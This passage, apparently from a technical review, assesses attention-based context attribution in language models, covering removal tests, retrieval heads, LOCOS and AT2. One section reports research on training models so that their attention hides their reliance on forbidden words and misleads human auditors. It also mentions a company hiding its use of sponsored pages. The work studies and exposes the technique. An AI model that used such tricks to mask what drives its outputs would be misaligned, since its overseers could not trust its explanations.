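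The lack of a unique attention-based explanation matters little for context attribution. When two documents state the same fact, a model could attend to either, and a good attribution method should still assign credit to both.

### Removing what the model attends to

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, came closest to testing whether attention weights predict what affects a model's output. They trained classifiers to sort questions by topic and reviews by star rating, with five or ten classes per task. They then set selected weights in the final attention layer to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and recomputed the output.

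Serrano and Smith found that removing the item with the highest attention weight nearly always affected the output more than removing a random item. In most of the exceptions, the two items had nearly equal weights. But in 84 to 90% of cases, neither removal changed the predicted class, even though these models usually spread their attention over ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith suggested that this was partly due to redundancy, since any of several sentences may show that a question is about sport.

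They next removed items in order of attention until the predicted class changed, and compared this with other orders, including one based on the gradient of the model's confidence in its chosen class with respect to each attention weight. In all 16 models that mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models without mixing, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

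Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance. The gradient had an advantage in their test, which set attention weights to zero, because it estimates the effect of changing those weights. An attention weight does not reflect what the attended vector contains, which is also why Kobayashi and colleagues measured vector lengths.

Serrano and Smith's test also removes vectors rather than text, so if the network has already copied a word's information to its neighbours, setting the word's weight to zero leaves the copies in place. The masking in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, in effect applies the same operation in every head of every layer of a transformer, so no copies can form. Serrano and Smith doubted that a changed decision would be a useful signal for language models, where almost anything can alter the next word. Measuring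 the fall in log-probability avoids this problem because it also detects changes too small to alter the word.

### Training a model to hide its attention

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked whether a developer could build a model that relies on certain words without appearing to. They chose a set of forbidden words for each task, such as "he" and "she", and added a penalty to the training objective:

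$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{t \in \text{forbidden}} \alpha_t\Big)$$

The penalty is zero if the forbidden words receive no attention and grows without limit as their share of attention approaches one. The constant λ sets the penalty's strength. For BERT, which has many heads, the penalty applied either to the average share across heads or to the largest share in any one head, the latter in case an auditor inspected heads one by one.

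| Model and task | Accuracy without the forbidden words | Normal training: accuracy, attention to them | With penalty: accuracy, attention to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, physician or surgeon | 93.3% | 96.4%, 50.3% | 96.4%, 0.08% |
| BERT, sentiment, average head | 50.4% | 90.8%, 59.0% | 90.9%, under 0.01% |
| BERT, sentiment, largest head | 50.4% | 90.8%, 96.2% | 90.7%, under 0.01% |

In the sentiment task, every word of the review was forbidden, and the rest of the input was an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. BERT could not have reached 90% accuracy without the review, yet its attention weights suggested that it hadn't used the review.

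The models got around the penalty in different ways. The BiLSTM passed the information to neighbouring words. When identifying gender from pronouns, it still classified over 99% of texts correctly after Pruthi and colleagues set the pronouns' weights to zero. A simpler model that couldn't pass information between words made the pronouns' vectors longer, so the pronouns still contributed strongly despite their tiny weights.

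The results also covered models that generate text. When copying a sequence, a task that resembles quoting from a document, a recurrent model normally put 98.8% of its attention on the token it was copying. A mild penalty on that attention reduced the share to 27.3% and left accuracy at 100%. A stronger penalty reduced the share to 0.02% and accuracy to 92.9%.

Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students highlighted biographies from the occupation task. When the highlights showed the original attention, the students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. When they showed the manipulated attention, the students judged that it had influenced none, although the model still relied on gender. They rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for how well they captured the reasons for the predictions, close to the 3.00 they gave the originals. The study is small, but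 it shows that an explanation can be plausible to readers without being faithful to the model.

This is strong evidence against using attention to audit a developer who has a motive to deceive. A company could in principle train a search model to draw on sponsored pages while attending mostly to others. The evidence is weaker for ordinary models, because ordinary training includes no such penalty. A removal test would also reveal the deception, because accuracy falls when the forbidden words are missing, as the first column of the table shows.

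### The case for saliency methods

By 2020, many researchers were trying to modify attention so that it would better explain model predictions. Bastings and Filippova (2020) questioned this effort in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. They observed that most of this work aimed to find which input words mattered most for a prediction, and that the implied user was a developer who needed a faithful answer. Saliency methods, which include gradients and removal tests, are designed for that purpose.

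Their main technical argument was that a gradient covers the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one point along the way, after information from different words may already have mixed. They also found it ironic to judge attention by its agreement with gradients, since a developer could simply use gradients if they are good enough to be the standard. They didn't consider the extra computation of a backward pass a serious obstacle.

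Bastings and Filippova (2020) argued that saliency methods are better suited than attention to showing model developers which input tokens matter most to a prediction. They accepted that attention might be justified for other users and goals, and they didn't claim that saliency methods are reliable, since some violate basic requirements. Removing words to see how the output changes also has a flaw. The damaged text may be unlike anything the model saw in training, and the output may change for that reason alone.

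Bastings and Filippova's argument for saliency methods over attention is less decisive for passages in a long prompt than for short classifier inputs. The amount of computation matters more when the context has 100,000 tokens and a service answers millions of questions. Covering the whole computation also doesn't guarantee a better prediction of what happens when a passage is removed. For example, the parsed attention method of Ding and colleagues found passages at least as influential as those found by contrastive saliency. Bastings and Filippova are right that attention has no special status as an explanation, but only measurement can settle which signal better predicts the effect of removal.

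### From one layer to hundreds of heads

The case for attention as an explanation is stronger in some ways for a language model than for the 2019 classifiers, and weaker in others. In a BiLSTM, information can travel between words without passing through the attention layer. In a transformer, information moves between positions only through attention, so a passage that no later token attends to, in any head or layer, cannot influence the answer. But attention to a passage doesn't prove that the passage influenced the answer, since a head can attend to it and take nothing useful from it.

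Attention also matters more in generation than in classification. Bastings and Filippova report that Vashishth and colleagues (2019) argued that critics had picked tasks where attention hardly matters. According to the review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), Vashishth and colleagues found that attention agreed with other importance measures on tasks with two texts, such as a question and a document, but not on tasks with one. Translation results from Pruthi and colleagues also suggest that the task matters. Fixing the weights at equal values cut the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 24.4 to 18.5. Jain and Wallace's correlations fit this account less well, because attention agreed with gradients no better on their question-answering tasks, which had two texts, than on single-text tasks.

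Attention is a less reliable explanation in deeper models, because each layer further mixes information across tokens. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) compared attention scores with the dependencies transformers had learned from data. The scores recovered much of the structure in one-layer models but little in deep ones. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a transformer trained on a number theory problem attended most to the inputs for the primes 11 and 13. When the researchers altered internal activations one position at a time, the position for 31 had the largest effect, although it received almost no attention. The position for 11 was not in the top ten. Neither experiment used text, and both scored single positions, which mixing affects more than whole passages.

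A classifier with one attention layer has one set of weights to accept or reject as an explanation, but a model with 1,024 heads has 1,024 sets for each generated token. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) averaged attention over heads and layers in language models that had been told not to use a certain word. The word's mention in the instruction received 0.012 of the attention when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. The study concludes that attention is "a *routing* signal, not a direct indicator of information use", but the averages could hide a few heads that behaved differently.

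Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether changing attention directly changes the predictions of generative models. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax, in every head and layer. This raised attention to these tokens by 16 to 24%. Predictions didn't change on GPT-2 or the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, showed signs of getting worse on the 3-billion-parameter version, and gave mixed results on OPT-1.3B. They conclude that average attention is "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

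The models were small, each Llama result came from two runs, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back, not at the longer distances where they looked for effects. Attention could predict the effect of removing a passage even if changing the attention weights doesn't affect the output, as a barometer can predict rain even though moving its needle doesn't change the weather. Attribution needs attention to be predictive in this way, and they didn't test whether it is.

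Summaries of the dispute often omit these distinctions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites the 2019 experiments as a reason to alter heads instead of looking at their weights. In its *Week 7* course notes, Bau Lab tells students not to trust raw attention as a measure of input importance and suggests attention rollout among the alternatives, although rollout did worse than the plain average in the ContextCite tests. Cohen-Wang and colleagues draw the narrower lesson that naive uses of attention are unreliable, and they ask whether a weighted combination of heads can predict the effects of ablation.

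### What would answer the critics

To test convincingly whether attention explains generated text, researchers would remove context passages for many answers, record how much the log-probability of each answer falls, and check whether the attention weights predicted the fall. Agreement with gradients or approval from readers would not be enough. Removing a passage can also disturb the model by damaging the prompt, so the result should hold whether researchers delete the passages or mask them.

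A test of attribution methods would need questions that the model can't already answer without the context. Otherwise every passage scores near zero, and the test can't show whether a method works. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) sets similar requirements for experiments that switch off single heads: a continuous measure that isn't stuck at its limit, fresh data not used to choose the heads, and matched controls. It also shows that results can depend heavily on how a head is switched off. A naive and a corrected method gave effects with a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

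A matched control for a passage would be another passage of similar length and position that shares as many words with the answer. Without this control, attention could succeed just by finding copied text, which a simple search could do with less computation. The hardest and most useful cases are passages that only support the answer or only influenced it, such as one the model didn't need or one it misread.

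The result should also hold for questions and model families that weren't used to design the method, since average attention worked on Llama and failed on Phi. An auditor who doesn't trust the developer would also need evidence that the scores still predict the effect of removing a passage after someone has trained the model to hide what it attends to.

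## Selecting the attention heads that follow evidence

An average over all heads can rank the wrong passage first even when several heads attend to the right one. Suppose 10 of a model's 1,024 heads put 0.60 of their attention on the passage with the answer. The other 1,014 attend regardless of content, putting 0.005 on that passage and 0.02 on another, perhaps because it comes last in the prompt. The average attention is then 0.011 on the right passage and 0.020 on the other. Averaging only the ten useful heads would rank the passages correctly, but this requires identifying them first.

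### Heads that copy

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that copy text from the context into the answer. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model has to answer a question about a short statement, the needle, hidden in a long unrelated text. One needle was that the best way to enjoy San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. Wu and colleagues checked that the models couldn't answer without the needle.

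In their definition, a head copies a token if its largest attention weight falls on that token inside the needle at the moment the model generates the same token. If k is the set of tokens in the needle and g is the set of tokens the head copies, its retrieval score is

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with contexts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and counted a head as a retrieval head if it averaged more than 0.1.

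Only about 3 to 6% of heads passed in all four model families tested, and 45 to 73% scored zero. Head scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its fine-tuned versions, but below 0.1 between families. Heads selected on a base model should therefore work for its fine-tuned versions, but a different family needs a new search. The same seems to hold for newer designs. *QRAE* (2026) found small sets of heads that respond to evidence in several models built for search agents, at different positions in each model. One of those models combines attention with another way of processing sequences, and its evidence heads were in the layers with full attention.

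Wu and colleagues then disabled the retrieval heads. With the top 50 masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on new needle tests, while masking random heads did much less damage. When only the strongest heads were masked, a model's answer might include the sandwich but omit the park. Masking more heads produced fabricated answers, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads cut the F1 score of Mistral-7B by 9.2% and 23.1% in two settings, while masking random heads had no significant effect. Masking also made little difference when the model answered exam questions directly, presumably because it relied on information stored in its weights.

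The errors that models made without any masking are more relevant to attribution, because in these tests the retrieval heads' attention matched what the model did, including its mistakes. When a model copied the wrong part of the text, its retrieval heads were attending to that part. When it made something up, they mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink.

### Scoring what a head writes

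The copying score misses heads whose information the model paraphrases, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out. If a document states that profits doubled and the model writes that earnings rose by 100%, the head that supplied the information gets no credit because the tokens don't match. That paper instead scores heads by how much attention passes from the question to the relevant context, according to *DySCO* (2026), which adopts the method. *AttnComp* (2025) also found heads in the middle layers of three models that gave noticeably more attention to relevant evidence. Neither approach needs matching tokens, but both measure only where a head attends.

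Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, measure what the head adds to the answer. Their method, LOCOS, computes the contribution of context token j, through one head, to the model's raw score for the correct answer token y:

$$\phi_{t,j} = a_{t,j} \; u_y^\top W_O v_j$$

Here a is the attention weight when the model generates token t, and W_O v is the value vector after the head's share of the output matrix transforms it. The model uses the vector u to compute the raw score of token y before the final softmax. LOCOS measures how far the weighted vector points towards the answer, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues had measured its length.

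In the paper's example, the answer is "Yuki" and the evidence is the phrase "Eiffel Tower". One head gives the phrase 0.30 of its attention but contributes almost nothing to the score for "Yuki", while another gives it 0.08 and contributes 1.3. Ranking by attention would place the first head higher, and both would have a copying score of zero.

LOCOS scores a head by adding up the head's contributions from the needle and subtracting the average contribution from an equally long stretch of the remaining text. It then averages the result over answer tokens and examples. A head that raises the answer's score by the same amount from every position gets a score of zero.

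Gema and colleagues tested the selection on NoLiMa, a needle test in which the answer depends on the needle's meaning and can't just be copied. They disabled each selected head by replacing its query vector with an average one, which removed the information specific to the question. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on 800 new examples, measured by ROUGE-L, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. With no heads disabled, the score was 0.401.

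| How the heads were selected | 5 heads disabled | 50 heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Copying score, ordinary needle tests | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Copying score, NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Disabling randomly chosen heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402, however many were disabled. Disabling 50 heads selected by LOCOS also brought the score close to zero in four of the other five models, and to 0.077 in the fifth.

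To test how much of this improvement comes from measuring what heads write, Gema and colleagues repeated the selection with the same contrast between the needle and other text, but used attention weights in place of contributions. Disabling the 50 heads selected this way left performance at 0.148 on Qwen3-8B, so about half of the improvement over the copying score came from other changes. On Gemma-3-27B, disabling 20 heads selected by attention reduced performance more than LOCOS did, to 0.118 compared with 0.369. The main advantage of LOCOS was consistency across models.

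LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's score, so disabling them will lower it, which could make the test circular. To check this, Gema and colleagues disabled the heads at the bottom of the ranking, which also contribute strongly to the answer but mostly from text outside the needle. The results stayed close to those for random heads, which largely addresses the concern.

The random control could be stricter, because LOCOS heads cluster in the late layers of several models, while the random heads came from any layer. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* also drew random heads from the same layers as the selected ones. Matching the layers made only a small difference on a copying task with GPT-2, where disabling one of the five selected heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for a random head from any layer and 0.051 for one from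 a matching layer.

The damage was also specific to using the context, since recall of well-known facts and simple arithmetic stayed near normal with the LOCOS heads disabled. With 50 of them disabled, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, whose questions need several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking objects through a long story. Disabling random heads changed accuracy by no more than 0.05 in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On MuSiQue, though, disabling heads selected by the copying score did more damage than disabling LOCOS heads in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1.

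LOCOS measures only a head's direct contribution to the final score and leaves out what later layers do with that head's output. When Gema and colleagues also ranked single heads by a causal test, the two rankings shared only two of their top ten heads on Qwen3-8B and three on Gemma-3-12B. They advise treating the selected heads as a group that matters together.

### Citing from a single head

*Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous 2026 submission to the Association for Computational Linguistics, goes further and uses one head to produce citations. It finds the head with what it calls a semantic probe:

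1. Let the model answer questions about 200 long documents, half in English and half in Chinese, and split the answers into clauses.
2. Use a separate model that compares sentences by meaning to find the source sentence closest to each clause. A similarity of at least 0.70 counts as a match and 0.65 or less as no match. Clauses in between are left out.
3. For each matched clause, compute the share of its tokens for which the head's largest weight falls in the matching sentence.
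4. For each unmatched clause, compute the largest share that falls in any single sentence, and count it as a penalty.
5. Choose the head with the highest average score after the penalty.

The probe gives credit for paraphrase, and the penalty excludes heads that always concentrate their attention somewhere. The selected head is in layer 19 for Qwen2.5-7B, layer 23 for Qwen3-8B and layer 13 for Llama-3.1-8B.

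The model then answers new questions without being instructed to cite. For each clause, the method averages the chosen head's attention over the clause's tokens, rescales the average to sum to one over the document, and adds up the weights within each source sentence. This gives a matrix A with a row for each clause and a column for each of the M source sentences.

To decide whether a clause needs a citation, the method subtracts a measure of how spread out the row is:

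$$U_i = -\frac{1}{\log M} \sum_{j} A_{ij} \log A_{ij}, \qquad \psi_{ij} = A_{ij} - U_i$$

U is the row's entropy divided by the maximum possible entropy. It is 0 when all the attention is on one sentence and 1 when the attention is spread evenly across all sentences. The method cites a sentence if its share is more than half the largest share and its score ψ is above −0.7. Otherwise it abstains.

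| Attention in the row | Largest share | U | Highest ψ | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.35 on two sentences, the rest even | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.37 | Both sentences |
| Even over 20 sentences | 0.05 | 0.65 | −0.60 | All 20 |
| Even over all 100 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −0.99 | None |

The middle row shows how lenient the threshold is. A reader would learn little from 20 citations on one clause, although real attention is rarely spread so evenly.

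On LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of 1,000 long-document questions and summaries, the method reached a citation F1 of 82.7 to 86.4 with four models. Prompting GPT-4o to write its own citations gave 65.6, and matching clauses to sentences by similarity gave 65.8 to 68.2. LongCite-8B, a model fine-tuned to write citations, scored 72.0 with the citations it wrote and 86.4 with citations read from its attention. Averaging the top ten heads instead of using only the best one lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 82.7 to 81.2, so even a few extra heads dilute the signal. Dropping the entropy term lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score to 78.9.

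These scores measure whether the cited sentences support each clause, as judged by GPT-4o. No one removed a sentence to see whether the answer changed. The probe also selects the head for its agreement with a model of sentence meaning. If the generating model had already learned a fact and its head attended to a sentence that happened to state it, the citation would still get a full score.

In one of the paper's examples, LongCite-8B is asked when the arena that hosted a hockey all-star game was completed, and it answers 1998. The model cites a sentence about the arena's names and location. The attention method cites a sentence saying that the game took place there, and the paper treats this sentence as the true evidence. But neither sentence, as quoted, contains the year.

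The rescaling step may also discard useful information. Wu and colleagues found that retrieval heads attend to the first token when a model makes something up. If a head puts 95% of its attention there and the remaining 5% on one sentence, rescaling over the document makes that sentence look like a strong source. A rule for abstaining could use the document's share of attention before rescaling.

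The threshold came from 50 of the benchmark's own examples, but this probably had little effect on a lead this large. The paper's limitations section is about an unrelated project on merging fine-tuned models, so it doesn't cover where this method fails.

### Layers that use the context

*Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts with a removal method, ARC-JSD, which deletes one context sentence at a time and uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much the model's predictions change at each token of the answer. It is a form of leave-one-out that compares the whole distribution over possible next tokens instead of only the probability of the token produced.

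They then applied the same idea inside the model. They used the model's final output matrix to convert each head's output into word probabilities, with and without the most influential sentence. On most of the datasets they tried, the heads whose probabilities changed most were mainly in the higher layers. This measure may favour late layers, as LOCOS can, because the final matrix converts their outputs more accurately.

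As a check, Li and colleagues masked the ten highest-ranked heads, which changed the answers by an average divergence of 2.23. Masking ten random heads gave 1.53, with a spread of 0.76. The difference is in the expected direction but smaller than the spread among random heads, so the evidence is much weaker than for LOCOS.

Besides the attention heads, the middle and higher MLP layers responded strongly to the missing sentence. These layers process each token's vector separately after attention has moved information between tokens. When Qwen2-1.5B answered that a mosquito has two wings, the probability of "wings" rose clearly after the MLP step in layer 23, which scores based on attention weights do not include.

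*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat et al., 2025) separates heads that use the context from heads that supply knowledge stored in the weights. It measures how much each head contributes when the model repeats a false answer stated in the context, and when the model answers correctly with no document. It computes these contributions with AttnLRP, which passes relevance scores backwards through the network. Heads that contribute more in the first case are in-context heads, and those that contribute more in the second case are parametric heads.

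Removing 20 in-context heads from Llama 3.1 hurt its answers about as much as removing 100 heads chosen by their attention weights, while removing random heads had little effect. Some in-context heads process the question and were most active in the middle layers, while others retrieve the answer and were most active in deeper layers. This division may explain why removing in-context heads also hurt answers to questions without a document.

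### Importance and pointing

Most of these experiments show that disabling certain heads harms the model's answers. Attribution requires heads whose attention ranks passages by their influence on the answer, and a head can be necessary for good answers without doing this. For example, the model needs the heads that process the question, but they attend to the question itself, so their attention reveals little about which document the model used.

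Results from image tasks suggest that the heads that attend most strongly to evidence are often not the ones that write the most information about it. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) studied models that must find the right image among several. It ranked heads by how strongly they attended to the image and, separately, by how much recoverable information about it they wrote. The two lists of 100 heads had only 35 to 47 in common.

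A head can also attend to a passage the model didn't use. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) identified heads that affect the answer. They ran a model on an original and a corrupted prompt, copied one head's output from the corrupted run into the original run, and measured how far the answer's probability fell. Around ten heads accounted for most of the effect when the model answered from the context. Basu and colleagues then attributed answers using the one whose attention was most concentrated.

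On long answers and summaries, removing the sentences this head identified changed the log-probability more than removing those chosen by prompting, text similarity or gradients. This is direct evidence that one head's attention can be used to find influential passages. But Basu and colleagues also tested the head when the model answered from memory. They replaced the answer in the context with something meaningless, such as a dash in place of "Seattle", and the model still answered correctly. The head attended strongly to the dash, so using its attention would have produced a citation to that sentence, even though the model could not have taken "Seattle" from that position. A rule based on entropy might not have prevented the citation, because the attention was concentrated.

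Kahardipraja and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They use what the heads write to decide whether the answer came from the context, and the heads' attention to locate its source there. They trained a simple classifier on how strongly each retrieval head wrote the first answer token. It distinguished answers drawn from the context from those drawn from memory with an AUC of at least 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A weighted combination of the heads' attention then found the source token in 97% of cases for Llama 3.1, 96% for Mistral and 84% for Gemma 2. AttnLRP did better, at 96 to 99%, but needed a backward pass.

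The classifier was trained on contexts with false answers, so an answer that matches the document is unlikely to have come from the model's memory. When the document and the model's memory agree, as they usually do in a search product, it is harder to tell which one the answer came from. Success also meant finding a copied token, which is easier than ranking the passages that support a paraphrase. A more direct approach is to choose heads by how well their attention predicts the effect of removing passages. AT2 does this by fitting a weight for every head.

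## Learning head weights from ablations

AT2 (Attribution with Attention) gives every attention head in a model its own coefficient and scores a passage by the weighted sum of the attention it receives. Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed random parts of many contexts, measured how the probability of each answer changed, and looked for the coefficients that best predicted these changes. This takes tens of thousands of model passes but is done only once for each model.

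### One coefficient per head

AT2 starts from the attention that a single head gives to a passage. For head h in layer ℓ, a passage s and an answer of n tokens,

$$A_{\ell h}(s) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \in s} a_{ij}^{(\ell,h)}$$

The passage's score is the sum of these values over all heads, each multiplied by the head's coefficient θ:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h} \, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

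If every coefficient is 1/(LH), the score is the average attention across all heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so AT2 learns 1,024 coefficients for it.

Changing the coefficients can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model has two heads and the context has two passages.

| Passage | Attention from head 1 | Attention from head 2 | Score, equal weights | Score, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 |
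|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.160 | 0.048 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.185 |

Average attention ranks A first because head 2 attends to it strongly. The attention weights alone can't show whether head 2's attention reflects how much each passage affects the answer, but removing the passages can. Suppose the logit of the answer's probability is 1.4 with both passages, 1.2 with only B, −1.8 with only A and −2.0 with neither. B then raises the logit by 3.2 and A by only 0.2.

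AT2 predicts each outcome by adding up the scores of the passages that remain. With equal weights, the predictions are 0.285, 0.125, 0.160 and 0, and their correlation with the logits is 0.66. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the correlation is 0.98, so training would move the weights in that direction. A perfect fit would need a slightly negative weight on head 2. AT2 allows negative weights, so it can give a distracting passage a negative score, which average attention cannot do.

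### Training on random ablations

With two heads and one example, almost any pattern is easy to fit. AT2 needs coefficients that work for answers it has never seen, so it learns them from many examples together:

1. Take 2,000 examples, each with a context and a question. Let the model answer, and split the answers into sentences.
2. For each example, draw 32 random ablations, masking every context token with probability one half.
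3. Compute the probability of the original sentence under each ablation and convert it to a logit.
4. Predict each logit by adding up the scores of the tokens that remain.
5. Adjust the coefficients to raise the correlation between predictions and logits, averaged over the examples.

If example e has ablations v₁ to v₃₂, and fₑ(v) is the probability of its sentence under ablation v, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{e=1}^{N} \text{corr}_k\Big( \text{logit} \, f_e(v_k), \ \sum_{s} v_{k,s} \, \text{score}_e(s) \Big)$$

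where corr is the Pearson correlation over the 32 ablations of one example. Correlation ignores scale. An answer whose logit varies by ten units counts as much as one whose logit varies by half a unit, and the coefficients only have to reproduce the pattern of the changes.

Training starts from equal coefficients, so AT2 begins as average attention and departs from it only where justified by the ablation results. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps, each with 512 examples and one random sentence from each answer.

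ContextCite also fits a linear model to random ablations, but it learns weights for the passages of one context, so they can't be reused for another. AT2 can reuse its weights across contexts because it learns them for the attention heads, which stay the same.

### Results on documents and reasoning

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with news summaries and three question-answering datasets. They compared it with average attention, the size of the gradient at each token's input vector, and ContextCite's procedure with 32 to 256 ablations per answer. They measured the top-5 drop and the LDS.

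AT2 beat average attention and the gradient throughout, and it roughly matched the per-answer ablations. This held for Phi-3.5-mini too, where average attention did badly. The same attention weights worked well with AT2's coefficients, so average attention failed on Phi because it weights the heads equally.

The learned coefficients may explain why the two models differ. On Phi-3.5-mini, the large ones are mostly in the middle layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, they are spread more evenly across the network, so averaging all heads equally may be closer to the best combination. For the football question, the Phi-3.5-mini head with the largest coefficient attended to words that looked relevant to the answer, while the head with the coefficient closest to zero attended to unrelated text.

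Coefficients learned from Dolly 15k, a general collection of instructions, did about as well as those learned from the same dataset as the test questions. Coefficients trained on single tokens also worked for scoring whole sentences. A developer can therefore train AT2 once on varied data, without knowing what users will ask or how the documents will be divided.

Another experiment traced answers to the model's own reasoning. Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate text before a short final answer, and a reader may want to know which steps led to the conclusion. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this thought attribution. They treated the sentences or tokens of the reasoning, along with any documents in the prompt, as passages. They used DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate a larger reasoning model, and took questions from a reading test and from surveys of opinion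 on global issues.

AT2 again beat average attention and gradients and did about as well as per-answer ablations. In one example, where the model had to judge the influence of the United Nations, tokens were highlighted if they scored at least a fifth of the maximum. Average attention highlighted nearly all of the reasoning, AT2 highlighted perhaps half, and 256 ablations highlighted little more than a remark about peacekeeping.

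These scores measure the influence of the written reasoning on the final answer, but they can miss a document's influence on the reasoning. If the model copies a date from a document into its reasoning and then into the answer, masking the document leaves the copy in place, and the document may get a low score. Tracing such an answer to its source takes two steps, from the answer to the reasoning and from the reasoning to the document.

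### Pruning the context

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to improve answers on HotpotQA, where each question needs information from two passages and most of the others are distractors. The model first answered with all the passages. AT2 scored the passages by their influence on that answer, and the model answered again with only the top few. On 4,000 questions, pruning with AT2 raised the F1 score more than pruning with average attention or with 32 ablations per answer.

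The test is useful because it deletes passages instead of masking them, and because it measures whether the new answer is correct instead of the log-probability of the old one. But measuring correctness means it tests influence only indirectly. Pruning can help only if the model drew on the right passages in its first attempt, even if its answer was wrong, and a method that simply found relevant passages would also do well. The coefficients also came from HotpotQA's own training questions, so the result is weak evidence of how well general-purpose coefficients would work.

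### The same recipe for images

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, applied AT2's method to models that reason about images. They divided each image into 16 to 128 regions, masked random sets of regions, and learned one coefficient per head from the masking's effect on each reasoning step. The table gives an idea of how large the gains can be, with scores for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking averaged over five kinds of task.

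| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Input gradient | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| Token activation maps | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Learned head weights | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

Random scores had an LDS of 0.31 rather than about zero, probably because they were all positive. Their sum then grows with the number of regions that remain, and so does the probability of the answer, so the two correlate. Average attention did only slightly better than this random baseline.

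Learned weights clearly outperformed average attention and the plain gradient, but only slightly outperformed the better methods that need no training. Kang and colleagues describe token activation maps as attention multiplied by the length of the value vector, much like the correction Kobayashi and colleagues proposed for text. If that description is complete, much of what is learned in training might be available from the value vectors. The learned weights were still about 80 times faster than these maps. Averaged over the four models, removing the regions one by one gave an LDS of 0.72 and a drop of 1.02, compared with 0.70 and 1.00 for learned weights.

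The study also tested how many training examples the method needs. Coefficients learned from 500 examples reached 82% of the performance of those learned from 10,000, while 1,000 examples reached 95% and 2,000 reached 99%. Replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network raised the share of variation explained only from 0.65 to 0.67, although the network had 256 times as many parameters.

Transfer between tasks was weaker than in the text experiments. Coefficients learned from maths problems had an LDS of 0.54 on scanned documents, compared with 0.70 for coefficients learned from documents. Training on a mixture of all five tasks gave an LDS at least as high as specialised training on three tasks and 0.04 lower on the other two. Dolly 15k also mixes summaries, information extraction and question answering, which may be why coefficients learned from it transferred so well. Training data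 probably has to be varied for the coefficients to work across tasks.

### When equal weights are enough

Learning head weights would be unnecessary if a fixed choice of layers worked as well. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrace*, compared the two on models that take text, images, audio and video. The passages were quotes from documents, whole images, or single seconds of sound or video. The default version of OmniTrace averages attention over the heads in the last third of the layers and sums it over each passage. The trained version learns a weight for every head in the model from 32 ablations per question, using AT2's correlation loss.

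To hide a passage, Yan and colleagues replaced it with blank text, a black image, black frames or silence of the same length. They compared how much the answer's log-probability fell with how much it fell when they hid the same number of random passages. The table gives the difference per token of the answer when they hid a fifth of each recording or two of 15 quotes.

| Model and input | Equal weights, late layers | Learned weights, all layers | Leave-one-out |
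|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, video | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, audio | 0.077 | 0.081 | 0.100 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, text and images | 0.351 | 0.374 | 0.368 |
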